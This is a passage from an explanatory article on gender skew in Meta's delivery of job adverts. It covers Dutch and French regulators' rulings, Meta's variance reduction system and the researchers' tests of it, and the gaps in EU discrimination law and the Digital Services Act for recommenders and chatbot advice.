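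The Institute also held that Meta must monitor how far its algorithm stereotypes and take steps to neutralise the effect. Meta had not shown that it did so. This duty goes further than a ban on using gender as an input, which would still allow proxies for gender.

HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* reported that the Institute had "ordered" Meta to change its algorithm. But the Institute's opinions are not legally binding. Dutch courts do take them into account.

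The Défenseur des droits reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. In the test it considered, women made up 94% of the audience for an advert for an early childhood care job, and men made up 85% of the audience for one for a pilot's job. In its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026), the Défenseur des droits explains that these results raised a presumption of indirect discrimination, and that research on other algorithms supported this presumption. It considered both sexes to be at a disadvantage. Each sex misses vacancies in fields where most workers are of the other sex, and women lose more if the jobs they miss are better paid.

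The Défenseur des droits recommended that Meta take the measures needed to make the display of job adverts non-discriminatory, and gave it three months. HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* quoted Meta's reply, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options".

The deadline passed in January 2026. The recommendation isn't binding under French law either, but if a company ignores one, the Défenseur des droits can issue a formal injunction with a new deadline and then publish a special report naming the company. The account of the case in the Défenseur's annual report, published in April 2026, doesn't mention whether Meta complied.

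### Whether likely interest can justify the gap

One of Meta's two defences is that it doesn't let advertisers target job adverts by gender. *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025) reports that this restriction applies in the United States, Canada and more than 40 European countries and territories. The restriction doesn't answer the complaint, because the gap appeared in test adverts that weren't targeted by gender.

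The other defence is based on users' interests. When Global Witness published its British results, Facebook replied that its system tries to "serve people ads they will be most interested in". Room in a feed is limited, so nobody can see every vacancy. A woman who doesn't see the mechanic's job may see one she prefers.

The delivery figures created a presumption that Meta had to rebut, and neither ruling depended on how many women want to be pilots or mechanics. Another platform might have good evidence that women and men respond differently to these adverts, and showing people relevant adverts could well count as a legitimate aim. But the platform would still have to show that the skew was necessary, which would be difficult.

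In the airline example, men are twice as likely as women to click, so an audience in proportion to interest would be two-thirds male, but the auction makes it entirely male. If 10,000 men see the advert, 200 click. If 5,000 men and 5,000 women see it, 150 click, including 50 women who would otherwise never have known about the job. Those 50 women are as interested as the men who clicked, so women's lower average interest is no reason to withhold the advert from them.

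The platform could also use evidence about the individual. Someone who has looked up flying lessons is a good candidate for the pilot advert, whatever their gender. If a woman searches for nursing jobs, the platform should show her nursing jobs, because she asked for them. The complaints were about adverts that appeared in people's feeds without their asking.

Users can't easily correct a wrong prediction of their interests. Ali and colleagues point out that Facebook users can remove some of the interests it has inferred, but not an inference that they wouldn't be interested in something, such as a job at a lumber yard. Neither the user nor the employer would learn of the missed opportunity.

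A platform that used gender directly would have an even weaker case. EU law generally allows no such justification for direct discrimination, and even accurate group averages may not make different treatment lawful. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge women and men different prices based on actuarial statistics. The ruling concerned prices, not adverts, but it is hard to see why a prediction about clicks should be treated more leniently when it keeps someone from hearing about a job.

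People who favour serving existing preferences can object to Facebook's results too, because the system didn't show the adverts to women who would have clicked on them. They would disagree with the regulators only if a platform predicted each person's interests well and the audience was still mostly male.

### Meta's variance reduction system

The United States has tried a remedy that takes no account of interest. In 2022 Meta settled a case in which the Department of Justice had accused it of discrimination in the delivery of housing adverts. It agreed to build a variance reduction system, which compares the people who see an advert with the people who could have seen it:

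$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{g} \left| \text{eligible share}_g - \text{actual share}_g \right|$$

Here $g$ is a group, such as women. The actual share is the group's share of the times Meta showed this advert. The eligible share is the group's share of all the adverts Meta showed to the advertiser's chosen audience over the past 30 days. If women's eligible share is 50% and Meta shows an advert to men 85% of the time, as it did with the French pilot advert, the variance is 35%. To reduce the variance to 10%, Meta would have to cut men's share to 60%.

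The system measures the variance while an advert is running and raises or lowers the bids for particular users. The part that adjusts the bids doesn't receive anyone's gender or race, and works from a numerical summary of the user, much like the embeddings in a recommender. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) remarks that if the system succeeds, the effect is the same as using gender and race directly. Unlike most debiasing methods for recommenders, which try to make users' genders unrecognisable, the system aims for a set balance in the final audience.

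The settlement set a target for the share of adverts that must stay within each limit. For housing adverts that Meta showed at least 1,000 times, 91.7% had to have a gender variance below 10%. For race, the figure was 81%. Imana and colleagues found several weaknesses in these terms:

- The measure counts how often Meta shows an advert, not how many people see it. An advert that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times has perfectly equal shares.
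- Meta could meet the target with small adverts and leave out large ones. In a sample of political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all showings.
- Meta can reduce variance by showing the advert less to the favoured group without showing it more to the other.

To test the system, the researchers ran 36 pairs of identical adverts and declared one of each pair as a housing advert, which switches the system on. None of the adverts was actually for housing, because Meta requires advertisers to declare all housing adverts. By its own measure, the system worked, reducing racial variance from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs used to measure it. Gender variance was already below 5% in 15 of the other 18 pairs, so there was less to correct.

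But the adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. For a hair product that Facebook tended to show to Black women, the system often reduced the advert's reach in both groups. When the researchers instead split an advert's budget between groups, they reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did, so adverts can be delivered equally without everyone seeing fewer of them.

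Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, without the same binding targets. When the researchers declared the hair-product advert as employment or credit, 55–60% of its audience was Black, compared with 43–44% when they declared it as housing and 60–65% with the system off. They tried only one advert and measured race rather than gender, but the result suggests that the system did much less where the settlement didn't require it.

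The settlement did not cover Europe, where the Dutch and French complaints arose. In the United States, court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Unless the parties extended it, Meta now decides whether to keep the system and how strictly to apply it.

### Films, shopping and chatbot advice

Ali and colleagues found that Facebook showed cosmetics adverts to audiences that were over 90% female. They thought this skew might reinforce stereotypes but was unlikely to have legal consequences in the United States, where the relevant laws cover housing, employment and credit.

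EU law reaches further, but it has gaps. Directive 2004/113 forbids sex discrimination in the supply of goods and services, but it doesn't apply to education or to the content of media and advertising, and it leaves employment to other laws. A streaming service that charged women more would break the rules, but one that showed them more romances could argue that its choice of films was media content. Arguably, though, the exclusion protects what a film or advert contains, not a platform's decision about who sees it. The Court of Justice does not appear to have settled the point.

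National law can be stricter than the directive. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the EU has only partly harmonised its members' discrimination law, so the same recommendations could be lawful in one country and unlawful in another. Protection also varies by characteristic. The EU's race directive covers education as well as goods and services, and it does not exclude media content. A service that chose films by users' race would therefore run a greater legal risk than one that chose them by gender.

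Chatbot advice is harder to classify. A chatbot is a service, and a private answer to one user doesn't look much like media content. But the exclusions for education and employment might cover advice on what to study or what salary to ask for. A separate directive on equal treatment at work bans discrimination in access to vocational guidance, which could include a chatbot's career advice. A lawyer would have to argue that a woman who gets a different list of careers from a man has less access to guidance, even though she got an answer just as quickly.

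The EU's Digital Services Act instead gives users some control over profiling, the use of personal data to predict what someone is like or wants. Platforms must explain the main factors behind their recommendations, and very large ones must offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. The Act also bans adverts based on profiling with sensitive data, which includes race, religion and sexual orientation but not gender. Platforms may not show any profile-based adverts to users they know to be minors, but this ban doesn't cover ordinary recommendations, so a sixteen-year-old girl could still get a feed of career videos based on her profile.

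The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had to go to court to get users the choice the Act promises. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court found that Meta had broken the rules on Facebook and Instagram. According to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026), the group complained that the feed without profiling was hard to reach and that the apps kept switching people back to the profiled one. A later judgment also went against Meta. EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* reports that the company now seems to comply to some degree in the Netherlands, but that the ruling doesn't help users in other countries.

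This right resembles the third position, because it lets users decide whether a system may use what it has inferred about them. But users can only accept all profiling or refuse all of it. A woman who wants a feed based on her interest in chemistry, but not on guesses about her gender, can't demand one under this rule.
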